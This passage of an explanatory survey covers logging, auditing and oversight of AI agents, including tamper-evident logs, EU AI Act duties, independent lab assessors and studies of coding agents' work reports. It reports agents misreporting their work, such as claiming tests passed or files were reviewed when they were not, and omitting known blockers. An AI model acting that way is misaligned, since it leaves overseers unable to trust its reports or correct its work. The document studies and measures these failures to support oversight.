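| A way for affected people to challenge an action | 1 |

The study measures only what documents describe, and a company may well have approval controls that it never wrote about. But Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the lack of information about checkpoints isn't simply due to short descriptions.

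When agents delegate tasks to each other, it is harder to establish who authorised an action. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one agent passes a task to another, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log contains the second agent's call but not the first agent's request or the choice of add-on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same failure in systems with good security. Every agent presents a valid identity, yet nobody can trace the final call back to the task that a person authorised. An intermediate agent may have dropped the person's limits when summarising the task, or one of the logs may have expired before the investigation began.

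A harness can prevent much of this by attaching an identifier for the original task to every call and requiring subagents to pass it on. This works less well when several companies run the agents, because each company holds only part of the record. Nian and colleagues list merging such partial records as an open problem.

### Protecting the record

Even a complete log is of little use to an outsider if the company, an intruder or the agent could have edited it. Nian and colleagues rank protection against such editing in four levels.

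At the lowest level, a log has no protection against tampering. Anyone with access to an ordinary database table can change an entry without leaving a trace. An *append-only* log accepts new entries but doesn't allow deletions or reordering. Its entries aren't linked cryptographically, so the protection depends on the storage system, and an auditor has to trust whoever administers it.

A *hash-chained* log includes in each entry a fingerprint that depends on all the entries before it. If *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry and H is the hash function, the fingerprint is

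*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ).

Changing the third entry changes *h*₃, which changes *h*₄ and every later fingerprint, so the altered log no longer matches the old final value. But someone who controls the whole file can change the third entry and recalculate everything after it. They can also cut off the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. Either change is detectable only if someone else holds a recent fingerprint. A principal could arrange this by having the harness send out the latest fingerprint every hour.

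At the top level, the harness *signs* entries, or batches of them, with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify the log without relying on the system that produced it. The chain is still needed, because deleting an individually signed entry leaves the other signatures valid. The key must also be kept out of the agent's reach. Signing an old log protects it only from then on, since an intruder may already have altered it.

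*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors agents' records in a blockchain, a public ledger with copies on many computers. It builds on older techniques, including Merkle trees, which arrange fingerprints in a branching structure so that an auditor can check one entry without reading the rest. Checking one entry in a log of a million takes about 20 fingerprints.

All of these methods can show that the entries are the ones the recording software wrote, but not that the software recorded everything the agent did. Suppose a harness logs emails but not file reads, and an agent copies the customer database and then sends twelve harmless emails. The log would contain twelve signed entries in an unbroken chain, and every check would succeed. Numbering the entries wouldn't expose the gap, because only logged actions get a number.

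The harness has to be designed to keep the log complete. If it runs each call only after saving the log entry, every call made through it is recorded. The remaining gap is whatever the agent can do without going through the harness.

### Cost, gaps and missing logs

Nian and colleagues support their proposal with three separate sets of measurements, all made with tools from their own group.

Researchers tested whether public software is ready for audits by using a program that scans source code without running it. The program reported 617 security problems in six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. It classed 269 of them as critical, and 64% concerned tools that accept the model's input without checking it. They argue that a system with such flaws can't be relied on to keep accurate records.

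This is indirect evidence, because a tool can accept dangerous input and still log it perfectly. The count also needs caution, because only 134 of the 617 findings fell into the scanner's highest confidence tier. Nian and colleagues ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and the automatic triage dismissed 615 of the 680 findings as probable false alarms. Many of those arose because OpenClaw is designed to trust its extensions, so the proportion may differ for the six projects.

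Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools, scans each call, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed and hash-chained record of the decision. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so nobody would notice the delay. These figures don't include the storage the records need or the time someone spends reading them.

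Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The 48 were not a random sample of real attacks, and even if they had been, a perfect score would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%. An attacker who knew the filter would presumably try something else.

The remaining experiments concern missing logs, for example when someone pastes the agents' output into a report without the technical data. The method slightly shifts each agent's word choices as it writes, in a pattern that only someone with a key can detect. In groups of four to six agents, an auditor with the key assigned between 82% and 87% of the tokens to the right agent. When a harsher test removed every agent identifier, accuracy fell to between 21% and 24%, compared with at most 4% for the other methods tested. Picking one of four to six agents at random would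 be right 17% to 25% of the time. The other methods' low scores suggest that the test is harder than choosing among four to six agents, but the result is still too weak to justify blaming a particular agent.

The method recovers who wrote which passage, but it can't show whether the agent queried a database or what arguments the query used. Someone also has to build the pattern into the agents' writing before the logs go missing, and a customer who rents a model over the internet usually can't control how it picks its words. Nian and colleagues have not tested the method against someone trying to erase the pattern, or audited one system from start to finish under all five conditions.

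### The privacy cost of logging everything

A full log of a database query includes the data the query returned. If an agent looks up customer records, the log becomes a second copy of them, often kept longer than the original and readable by different people. An intruder who gets into the log finds sensitive results from many tasks in one place.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that thorough records can conflict with the principle of data minimisation in European privacy law, under which an organisation should process only the personal data it needs. They name redaction, selective recording and restricted access as possible answers, but do not establish which would leave the record good enough for an audit. Their own proposition shows that redaction is risky because it may delete the field that a rule depends on.

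It therefore makes sense to choose which fields to log based on the rules being enforced. To enforce a limit of ten customers per query, a company needs the number of records returned but none of their contents. It can also save a hash of the results, so that anyone who later produces the original data can prove it is the same. A plain hash of a telephone number offers little protection, since an intruder can hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a secret random value to the number before hashing prevents this. The drawback of logging so little is that investigators may lack the data to answer a question nobody anticipated.

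Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving different readers different views of the same record. Developers need the full sequence of steps. A passenger whose booking an agent cancelled may need to know only what action affected them, under what authority it was taken, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected. A common identifier would link each view to the full entry. They also cite research in which keeping records for accountability raised worries about surveillance, and the people being recorded resisted it. A log of an agent's work in an office also records the people it works with, including how quickly they approve things and what they ask for.

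### Legal duties to keep logs

The principal can get a log from its own harness, but often another company runs the agent, and people affected by an action have no contract with the principal or that company. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs it controls, generally for at least six months. Article 26 places a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and also requires it to monitor the system's operation. Article 21 allows a public authority to demand the provider's logs with a reasoned request.

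None of these duties applies yet. The main group of high-risk systems was due to come under them on 2 August 2026, but the amended *Article 113* postpones this to 2 December 2027. That group includes systems used in education and employment, according to the law firm Garrigues, while the date for AI embedded in regulated products is now 2 August 2028. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory bodies. Even after these dates, an agent that merely writes to customers would usually fall outside the high-risk class, though one that ranks job applicants would fall inside it.

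The Act also leaves most of the log's contents unspecified. It lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, including the identities of the people who verified a match. A provider could therefore satisfy Article 12 with a log that has no field for approvals.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that such a log can't support many of the yes-or-no findings a regulator or court would want to make about particular events, such as whether protected data left a controlled environment. To support such a finding, a record needs a *typing*, which assigns events to the categories the law uses, and the *relation* between events on which the finding depends. An entry showing that an agent sent a file lacks the typing if it doesn't show that the file contained protected data or that the recipient was outside the organisation.

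Janssen gives the example of two agents in one firm. One is permitted to read confidential documents about a planned deal, and the other is permitted to write to the trading desk. The law is broken only if information from the documents reached the traders, and a list of permitted reads and messages doesn't show whether it did. The record would have to trace the content of the message back to its source. This isn't always possible, because summarizing may remove traces of the source, and information may pass through a model's internal state or through a person who looked at both screens.

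By the same reasoning, an intact tamper-evident log may still not be enough to answer the question. Janssen claims that typing and relation are necessary but not sufficient, because a record with both may still be incomplete or dishonest. The report includes a plan to test this claim by giving three panels of experts the same cases with different kinds of record, but it has no results yet.

"Necessary" may be too strong for a court. Janssen counts a question as answered only if some procedure gets the right answer from the record in every case, but courts often decide on the balance of probabilities and combine a log with other evidence. If the second agent's message quoted a price that appeared only in the confidential documents, a judge might well be satisfied without any record of where the price came from. A bare log can shift the odds, as the noisy test record does, and Janssen's criterion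 identifies the questions for which it can't do more than that.

Janssen considers Article 14 of the Act a better basis for human oversight than the logging duty. Article 14 requires that people can understand a high-risk system, intervene and override it. A log of executed actions doesn't show whether anyone with the authority to stop the agent had time to do so. To demonstrate effective oversight, a company would need to record who was on duty, what they could see and how long they had to act.

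### Outside assessors

AI developers also use agents inside their own companies, where no customer sees the logs. METR has published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk that developers lose control of their most advanced systems. Outsiders can judge how a company's internal agents behave only if someone independent reads the internal records, because a published summary is the company's own account, like an agent's report on its work.

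Two of METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much the terms of access matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. The reviewers could therefore judge whether the report's reasoning was coherent, but not whether the underlying records supported it. Anthropic could also veto publication or redact any part of the review, although it made no redactions.

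Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Outside evaluators can examine that material and publish their conclusions.

The first assessment to follow was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examined the speed of AI research rather than misconduct by agents, but it tested the arrangement. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published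 a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence showed.

OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. Both companies granted access voluntarily, so an assessor who asks for a particular transcript depends on an agreement the company helped write.

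## What agents leave out of their own reports

An outside assessor can ask for the logs, but most people who delegate work read the agent's own report and perhaps glance at the result. A report can fail them in several ways. Suppose the account manager receives something fuller than "email sent":

- The agent may *omit* an action. "Email sent" leaves out the blocked draft altogether.
- It may mention an action *without usable detail*. From "I revised the draft after a policy check", the manager learns that a check intervened, but not whether the agent removed the sensitive detail or only reworded it.
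- It may make an *unsupported claim*, such as "I removed the customer's details" after a run in which it only reworded them.

A work report is *faithful* if the record of the work supports every claim in it. "Email sent" is faithful, because the agent did send the email. So a principal who checks only whether a report is faithful will not learn about the block.

### How many actions a report mentions

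*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the logs their harnesses recorded. The data came from SWE-chat, a public corpus of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects and agreed to have the sessions logged. The corpus contains 355,942 tool calls, and 82.9% of the sessions used Claude Code.

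A language model split each closing message into separate claims. Simple rules, or the model where the rules failed, then matched each claim to at most one logged action. The measure of omission is

omission = 1 − (logged actions that some claim refers to / all logged actions).

In the 5,115 sessions that had both a report and a log, the average report left out 90.6% of the actions and referred to about one in eleven.

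Much of this omission occurs because reports are far shorter than sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. With those numbers, the omission rate can't fall below 55/59, or 0.93, however good the report is. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured a median of 0.949. A claim like "I read the whole payment module" also counts as one action, even if the agent opened twenty files.

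The measure also makes reports look worse than they are because it takes only the last message of a session, while the log covers the whole session. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger collection that includes most of SWE-chat and found that the median Claude Code session had five messages from the user. An agent that reported on the first four requests as it finished them gets no credit for those reports.

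In the agents' defence, a summary has to omit most actions, because otherwise the principal might as well read the log, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept this. A report's quality depends on which actions it leaves out, but the measure gives a deleted folder the same weight as an opened file. In SWE-chat, 1,148 tool calls (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands such as recursive deletions. Reports that mentioned all of these calls and nothing else would still omit 99.7% of the actions, and many principals would be happy with them. Although the 9.4% figure is good evidence that a report can't replace a log, it does little to show that agents leave out what the principal needs.

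Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested how much of the log a reader could reconstruct. They gave a model the report alone and asked it to list the actions the report implied, using six types: reading, writing, running commands, fetching things from the network, managing tasks or subagents, and other. They scored the list with a measure called F1, which here works out as

F1 = 2 × matching actions / (actions in the list + actions in the log).

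The average score was 0.202. The paper describes this as recovering about a fifth of the log, which overstates the result. A reader who correctly lists seven of 59 actions and lists no wrong ones scores 14/66, or 0.21, but has recovered only 12% of the log. The reader also only had to name the type of each action, so "edited a file" counted as correct whichever file it was.

Sparse reports were a poor warning sign that the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where this happened.

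### Reports that resemble the plan

An agent that departs from its plan might still describe its work as if it had followed it. To test this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turned the stated plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* into sequences of the same six action types. They compared the sequences using LCS, the length of the longest series that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed:

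divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

repair = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|

Here |*P*| is the number of steps in the plan and |*R*| is the number of claims in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read the code, edit it and run the tests. It reads, edits, reads again and stops, but reports that it read the code, fixed it and ran the tests. The log contains two of the three planned steps in order, so divergence is 1/3. All three claims in the report match the plan, but only two match the log, so repair is also 1/3. A positive repair value means that the report is closer to the plan than to the work.

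Divergence averaged 0.357 in the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan. In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, median repair was zero and repair was positive in 38.7%, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). Reports usually matched the log better when agents had followed their plans exactly, and leaned towards the plan when agents had abandoned it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich connect this with Suchman's view that people afterwards reconstruct much of the appearance of following a plan.

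However, the formulas build in part of this relationship. If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order. Anything the report shares with the plan it then also shares with the log, so repair cannot be positive. In general,

repair ≤ divergence × |*P*| / |*R*|,

which means that the highest possible repair score rises with divergence. Some correlation could therefore appear even if agents wrote their reports without any regard to their plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three sequences and found almost the same relationship, but that doesn't remove the shared ceiling. One way to find out how much is left would be to recompute both measures with plans borrowed from other sessions.

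### A check that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how often the log failed to support a claim. They used a model, the adjudicator, to decide the cases that simple rules couldn't settle. To test it, they coded 99 of the claims it judged by hand, without seeing its verdicts.

The adjudicator found support for 66 of the 99 claims and the human coder for 36. They agreed on 55. That sounds better than it is, because two judges who say "supported" that often would agree on about 45 claims by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

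kappa = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185.

Agreement between the adjudicator and the human coder was much closer to chance (0) than to perfect agreement (1). The adjudicator's mistakes mostly favored the agent. It credited the agent in 37 cases where the human coder didn't, and withheld credit in seven where the human coder gave it.

This procedure classed 35.3% of all claims as unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich publish the number but draw no conclusion from it, which seems right. They regard it as a lower bound because the adjudicator was lenient. The hand-coded sample can't be used to calculate a corrected figure, since it contains only the harder claims and they chose it to cover each kind of verdict. The problem matters less for omission, even though the adjudicator decided about half of the matches there too. A lenient adjudicator counts too many actions as reported, so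 correcting for leniency would only raise the omission figure.

The hand-coded cases are more informative than the rate. One agent reported "All tests pass" after only reading files and searching the text of the tests. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code), but its log contained only commands for inspecting an earlier automated run. A principal can look for such cases by searching the log for the command that would have produced the claimed result.

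### Mentioned but not explained

Counting mentions doesn't measure whether the reader learns anything from them. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions. An agent worked on 37 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, in four stages: investigate, fix, test, and assess the remaining risk. After each stage, a model extracted facts from the record, such as failures, decisions and risks, and wrote questions about a sample of them. A model then answered the same questions from different material, and a judge gave each answer full, half or no credit.

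| What the answers relied on | Score on 4,799 questions |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports so far | 52.0% |
| Everything the terminal displayed | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |
| The agent itself, when asked directly | 93.6% |

The terminal history averaged 25,477 characters, about four times the reports' average of 6,564. Even in the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the agent's fix, readers of the reports scored 57.1% at the last stage, while readers of the full record scored 91.9%. A separate pipeline, in which a DeepSeek model wrote, answered and graded its own questions, produced nearly the same gap between reports and record (39.8 points, compared with 40.7).

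The design gives the full record an advantage because all the questions come from it. Xu and colleagues also dropped questions that the full record couldn't at least partly answer, but this changed the gap by only about half a point. More seriously, many questions may concern details that a good summary should omit, so they had two models label 200 questions by whether the answer would matter to a supervisor's decisions. Of the 125 that both models considered relevant, reports supported 55.3% and the full record 91.4%.

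The material missing from agents' reports includes things that at least two models judged a supervisor would want to know. This is the best available reply to the argument that agents leave things out because summaries must be short. However, no human supervisor took part, and one of those models had also generated the questions.

One of the missing facts was a risk in a fix to Django, a widely used web framework. With certain custom user accounts, someone who changed their password and then opened the site on another device could get a server error instead of a normal logout. The agent noticed this while working but did not convey it in its reports.

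The agent answered almost every question correctly, so a principal could have learned about the risk by asking. But people rarely ask about a problem they've never heard of. An account manager who doesn't know that a check blocked the first draft has no reason to ask what changed in the second. A principal can ask a standing question, such as "Did anything stop you along the way?", without knowing about a specific problem.

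Often the agent had mentioned what readers missed, but without enough detail. In another Django task, its report referred to a test with a fake version of the database program "psql". The agent had written two test scripts with different purposes, and no reader could work out what each did. Two annotators examined 195 facts that readers had missed. After weighting, one attributed 55.4% of the gap to facts that the report mentioned without enough detail and 42.1% to facts it did not mention at all. The other attributed 59.2% and 33.7%. Many of the mentions that lacked detail would still count in a report's favor under the omission measure.

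Xu and colleagues then tried to repair the reports by adding one more bare mention of each of 99 facts that the reports had mentioned too vaguely. Scores changed by −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When they added supporting evidence instead, scores were 18.9 points higher than with the bare mention. They could see the correct answer when they selected the evidence, so the experiment identifies what the reports were missing but is little help in estimating how much better an agent's own reports could become.

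In another experiment, a model rewrote the reports from the full record while keeping them about the same length. On the stages tested, the score rose from 67.2% to 75.5%. A rewrite aimed at the kinds of fact that reports usually lack scored 75.7%, which was not detectably better than the ordinary rewrite. Some of the space in the original reports was evidently wasted, so brevity explains only part of the gap. But the rewriting model could freely consult the whole record, which an agent deep into a long task may not be able to do.

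If the principal will accept longer reports, asking for particular kinds of fact makes a large difference. Xu and colleagues left the original reports in place and appended different summaries, then looked at questions whose answers a reader couldn't infer from other information:

| Summary added to the reports | Score on these questions | Median length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 3.1% | 1,573 |
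| Summary aimed at commonly missing kinds of fact, kept short | 11.0% | 1,461 |
| Summary with a fixed structure | 28.1% | 3,184 |
| Summary aimed at commonly missing kinds of fact, longer | 60.2% | 5,694 |

The score was 1.7% without any added summary, so the agent's usual closing summary is almost useless for learning about surprises. A principal who wants to hear about failed attempts has to ask the agent to report them and then read more than three times as much.

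It is less clear whether a supervisor would act on the extra facts. Xu and colleagues used a model as the supervisor and had it write the agent's next instructions. The instructions changed 18.9 percentage points more often when the researchers gave the model a fact missing from the reports than when they repeated one it already had. They found only limited evidence that the changed instructions used the missing fact.

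### Claims the record does not support

The remaining failure is what most people would call a false report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, call a claim unfaithful if the record contradicts it or if it goes beyond what the record establishes. If an agent reports a bug as fixed but its checks don't establish that, the claim is therefore unfaithful even if the fix later turns out to work.

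To classify agents' mistaken claims, researchers collected SWE-chat cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the mistake. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories with eleven subtypes. A claim can belong to more than one category.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository |
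| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed one audio component for the silence without having isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported the new version as healthy on the strength of a health check of the old one |

Overstated success has three subtypes. In 110 claims, the agent declared the work complete although a required part was missing. For example, one agent replaced the text boxes in one form with menus and reported that all changes were in place, but the page used other forms, which still had text boxes. In 71 claims, the software failed under a condition that the agent had promised to handle. In the other 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program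 that would load it, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it.

The agents in these examples rarely make things up outright. The agent that pushed to the wrong repository had merged the changes correctly and passed 225 tests. A principal who sees real edits and passing tests may trust the rest of the report too much, because the agent's conclusions are usually what don't match its work.

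The percentages in the table cover only mistakes that users noticed and agents conceded. Users readily notice overstated success because they try the software and it fails, but a wrong explanation of a bug can go unnoticed indefinitely if the fix works. The real share of overstated success may therefore be lower than 69.3%.

Yang and colleagues made an estimate that doesn't depend on complaints by sampling SWE-chat sessions at random and taking one report from each. One researcher compared the claims with the record of the preceding work, and another checked the annotations. Of the 435 reports in scope, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. The researchers didn't count a claim as unfaithful if they couldn't settle it from the record, so the true rate could be higher. The rate also depends on how much agents write, since a report with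 more claims has more chances to include an unfaithful one.

### What corrections cost

Yang and colleagues also found that after users challenged a claim, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.29 further user messages and 12.71 minutes. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took much longer than the rest. The slowest tenth each took more than 32 minutes.

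The minutes cover the agent's responses and the running of its tools, including time spent finishing or repairing the work. They exclude the time between the agent's message and the user's next one, when the user was reading or doing something else, so the amount of human attention spent is unknown. If the agent had admitted that its changes hadn't reached the right repository, someone would still have had to push them there. An honest report would have saved only the time the user spent believing the work was finished and then finding out otherwise.

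Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in a random sample from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably about the broken software rather than the report.

### Checking claims against the trajectory

A principal who has the trajectory can have another model compare it with the report. Yang and colleagues built such a checker, FaithDetector, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives only the complete report and the record of the work that preceded it. It picks out the checkable claims, searches the record for evidence using the taxonomy's categories, and returns a verdict on each claim with supporting excerpts. The baseline was the same model, given the same material and a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

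They compared both with the human annotations on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The main score, macro-F1, averages the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims so that the more common faithful claims don't dominate.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Share of unfaithful claims it found | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of its alarms that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |

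These rates imply that about 480 of the claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed roughly 60 of them and raised about 40 false alarms, while the baseline missed nearly 200 and raised about 80 false alarms. In one case, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", although the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. Only FaithDetector caught this. In one of its false alarms, FaithDetector flagged an agent's claim that a standard installation command had created a file. The command normally creates that file, but nobody had checked that it was there.

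The comparison doesn't show how much the taxonomy itself helped, because FaithDetector also follows a more detailed procedure than the baseline. Yang and colleagues also warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector. Still, the result is encouraging for a principal who keeps trajectories, since even the one-sentence request was enough to find more than half of the unfaithful claims.

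This kind of checking covers only what the agent chose to claim. A report that said only "Email sent" would pass, even though it left out the blocked draft. Yang and colleagues point out that rewarding only the absence of false claims favours leaving things out, which becomes a practical problem once developers use such scores in training.

### Why the figures can't be compared

Tang and colleagues give the broadest count. They used a model to search 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent, then made a second pass to discard cases that the conversation didn't support. Of the 16,118 episodes left, 22.58% (about 3,640) involved an agent misreporting its own work, so at most 18% of the sessions contained such an episode. The count leaves out false reports that fooled the developer and problems that the developer fixed without complaining.

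These episodes made up a growing share of problems over the study period, September 2024 to April 2026, but the overall rate of problems fell, so the larger share doesn't establish that agents misreported their work more often.

NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of files and compared the final reports with the transcripts, rather than relying on complaints. In two thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open some of the files. In about four fifths of those runs, or just over half of all runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs with such claims as in runs where they opened every file. The hidden action here is a failure to open files, which a log of opened files would reveal immediately.

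Each of these percentages is a share of something different:

| Study | Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | 9.4% | Logged actions that the closing message referred to |
| Xu and colleagues | 52.0% | Credit on questions about the work, answered from reports |
| Yang and colleagues | 37.24% | Sampled reports with at least one unfaithful claim |
| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% | Problems raised by developers that involved misreported work |
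| NolanSmyth and colleagues | About 80% | Incomplete reviews that the agent did not disclose as incomplete |

A single report could mention 5% of the actions, support half of the answers and contain no unfaithful claims. The 52.0% and the 0.202 F1 score both measure what a reader can recover, but the difference between them isn't meaningful because the first counts answers about particular facts and the second counts types of action.

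Three of the studies also share a data source, SWE-chat. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich relied on it, as did Yang and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of their sessions from it. Yang and colleagues also found their admitted cases through Tang and colleagues' labels. If SWE-chat is unusual, all three studies are affected. The developers in it work in public repositories and chose to record their sessions, and sessions whose results they abandoned may be missing. Xu and colleagues and NolanSmyth and colleagues generated their own runs, so their results are more independent, but their tasks are more artificial.

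All five studies concern work with code or files. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for other kinds of agent work to test, but one collection they examined included only the agents' actions and nothing the agents had written. Researchers have done little to measure how well agents report on their correspondence with customers.

### Omission and intent

Newer models don't necessarily report more completely. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

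OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", and the summary relayed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) refers to "known obstacles". If the agent knew about an obstacle, it did not leave it out through ignorance. But deception ordinarily also requires an aim to mislead, and an omission can have other causes. The model may have learned to end its reports by presenting the work as complete, or may not have thought the user wanted to hear about the obstacle. The effect of the added instructions fits these explanations, but an agent that preferred to hide its difficulties might also disclose them when told to.

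The other studies don't establish intent either. Xu and colleagues' agent could answer questions about facts missing from its reports, so it still had the information, but this doesn't show why it left them out. The agents in Yang and colleagues' cases admitted their mistakes after a user objected, which doesn't show that they knew about them earlier. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say their results don't show intent. They suggest that reports may lean towards plans because training favours coherent stories, or because the model uses the plan as an outline for its summary.

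A principal can get a better report without settling this. The account manager can tell the agent to list every check that stopped it and what it changed afterwards, then compare the list with the refused calls in the harness log.

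## Making honest reporting pay

The account manager can check a list of blocked drafts against the harness log. But a log of searches and tool calls may not show whether an agent three days into a research task is close to an answer or has made no progress. If only the agent knows, the principal has to rely on the agent's report and give it a reason to be truthful. Economists have worked out how to give such a reason to contractors who would rather take the money than work, and OpenAI has tried to train a model to report truthfully.

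### Progress that only the agent can see

Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, study a project with two stages, such as finding a promising compound and then showing that it works in animals. The principal pays the running costs, and the agent either works or secretly diverts the money. While the agent works, breakthroughs arrive randomly at the same average rate in both stages. Only the agent sees the first breakthrough, and it can't prove that the breakthrough happened, but everyone can see the second, which completes the project. They cite a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners said they had come across false reports, most often in estimates and status updates.

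If the project had only one stage, a deadline and a reward that shrinks over time would be enough to keep the agent working, but a single deadline fails when there are two stages. Suppose each stage takes ten days of work on average, and an agent without the first breakthrough has one day left. Its chance of making both breakthroughs that day is about 0.5%, so it does better by diverting the last day's money. Halving the remaining time halves what the agent can divert but cuts its chance of success to about a quarter of what it was, so no limited reward keeps it working to the end.

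The principal could cancel the project if the agent reports no progress by some earlier date. But an agent that had made no progress would then claim some and divert the money until the final deadline. Paying the agent to admit a lack of progress would make it report honestly, but the work would stop.

Green and Taylor's best contract works as follows:

1. The principal funds the project until a *soft deadline* and asks for no reports before then.
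2. If the project is still unfinished, the principal asks whether the agent has made the first breakthrough.
3. An agent that answers yes gets a short, fixed time to finish. If it misses this hard deadline, the principal cancels the project.
4. An agent that answers no goes on probation. The principal keeps paying but may cancel at any moment, at random and at a constant rate.
5. An agent that reports the breakthrough during probation gets the same fixed time to finish as in step 3.

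The agent receives a reward only if the project succeeds. If λ is the rate of breakthroughs, *c* the running cost per day and Π the value of the finished project, the time *D* allowed after a report of progress solves

(λ*D* + 2) · e^(−λ*D*) = (λΠ − 2*c*) / (λΠ − *c*).

Suppose the project costs $1,000 a day, the finished work is worth $60,000, and the agent gains $500 from each day it diverts the money. The right-hand side is then 0.8, *D* is 14.7 days, and the best soft deadline is day 19. During probation the principal cancels at a rate of 1/*D*, or about 7% a day, so an agent that never makes progress lasts 14.7 days on average.

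That average makes false progress unprofitable. An agent that lies gets 14.7 days of certain funding and can divert about $7,330. If it tells the truth and diverts the money during probation, it expects the same $7,330. The contract sets the reward for success just high enough that working during probation is worth that amount too. The agent gains nothing by lying, but because all three options are worth the same to it, the contract relies on it to choose to be honest and work.

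An agent that really has made the first breakthrough strictly prefers to report it. It needs only one more breakthrough, so a fixed period suits it well, and not reporting would expose it to random cancellation.

In this example, an agent that always works has a 57% chance of finishing by day 19, before anyone asks for a report, and about an 85% chance of finishing eventually. In the remaining cases, the principal cancels a project that was still worth continuing. These cancellations are needed to get effort and honesty from an agent the principal can't observe.

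Green and Taylor also find that the principal benefits from making progress reports slightly costly to file, even if a false report costs no more than a true one. An agent without progress always incurs this cost if it lies at the soft deadline, while an agent making progress may finish before then and never have to file. The cost therefore discourages lying more than it burdens honest agents, and the principal can allow a little more time after a report of progress. However, keeping the agent ignorant of its own progress leaves the principal worse off.

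None of this is necessary when the principal can verify the first stage, as in Kim's model of milestones, because the principal can then cancel at an intermediate date without encouraging false claims. The contract doesn't influence an AI agent that doesn't care whether its run continues.

### Invented and postponed setbacks

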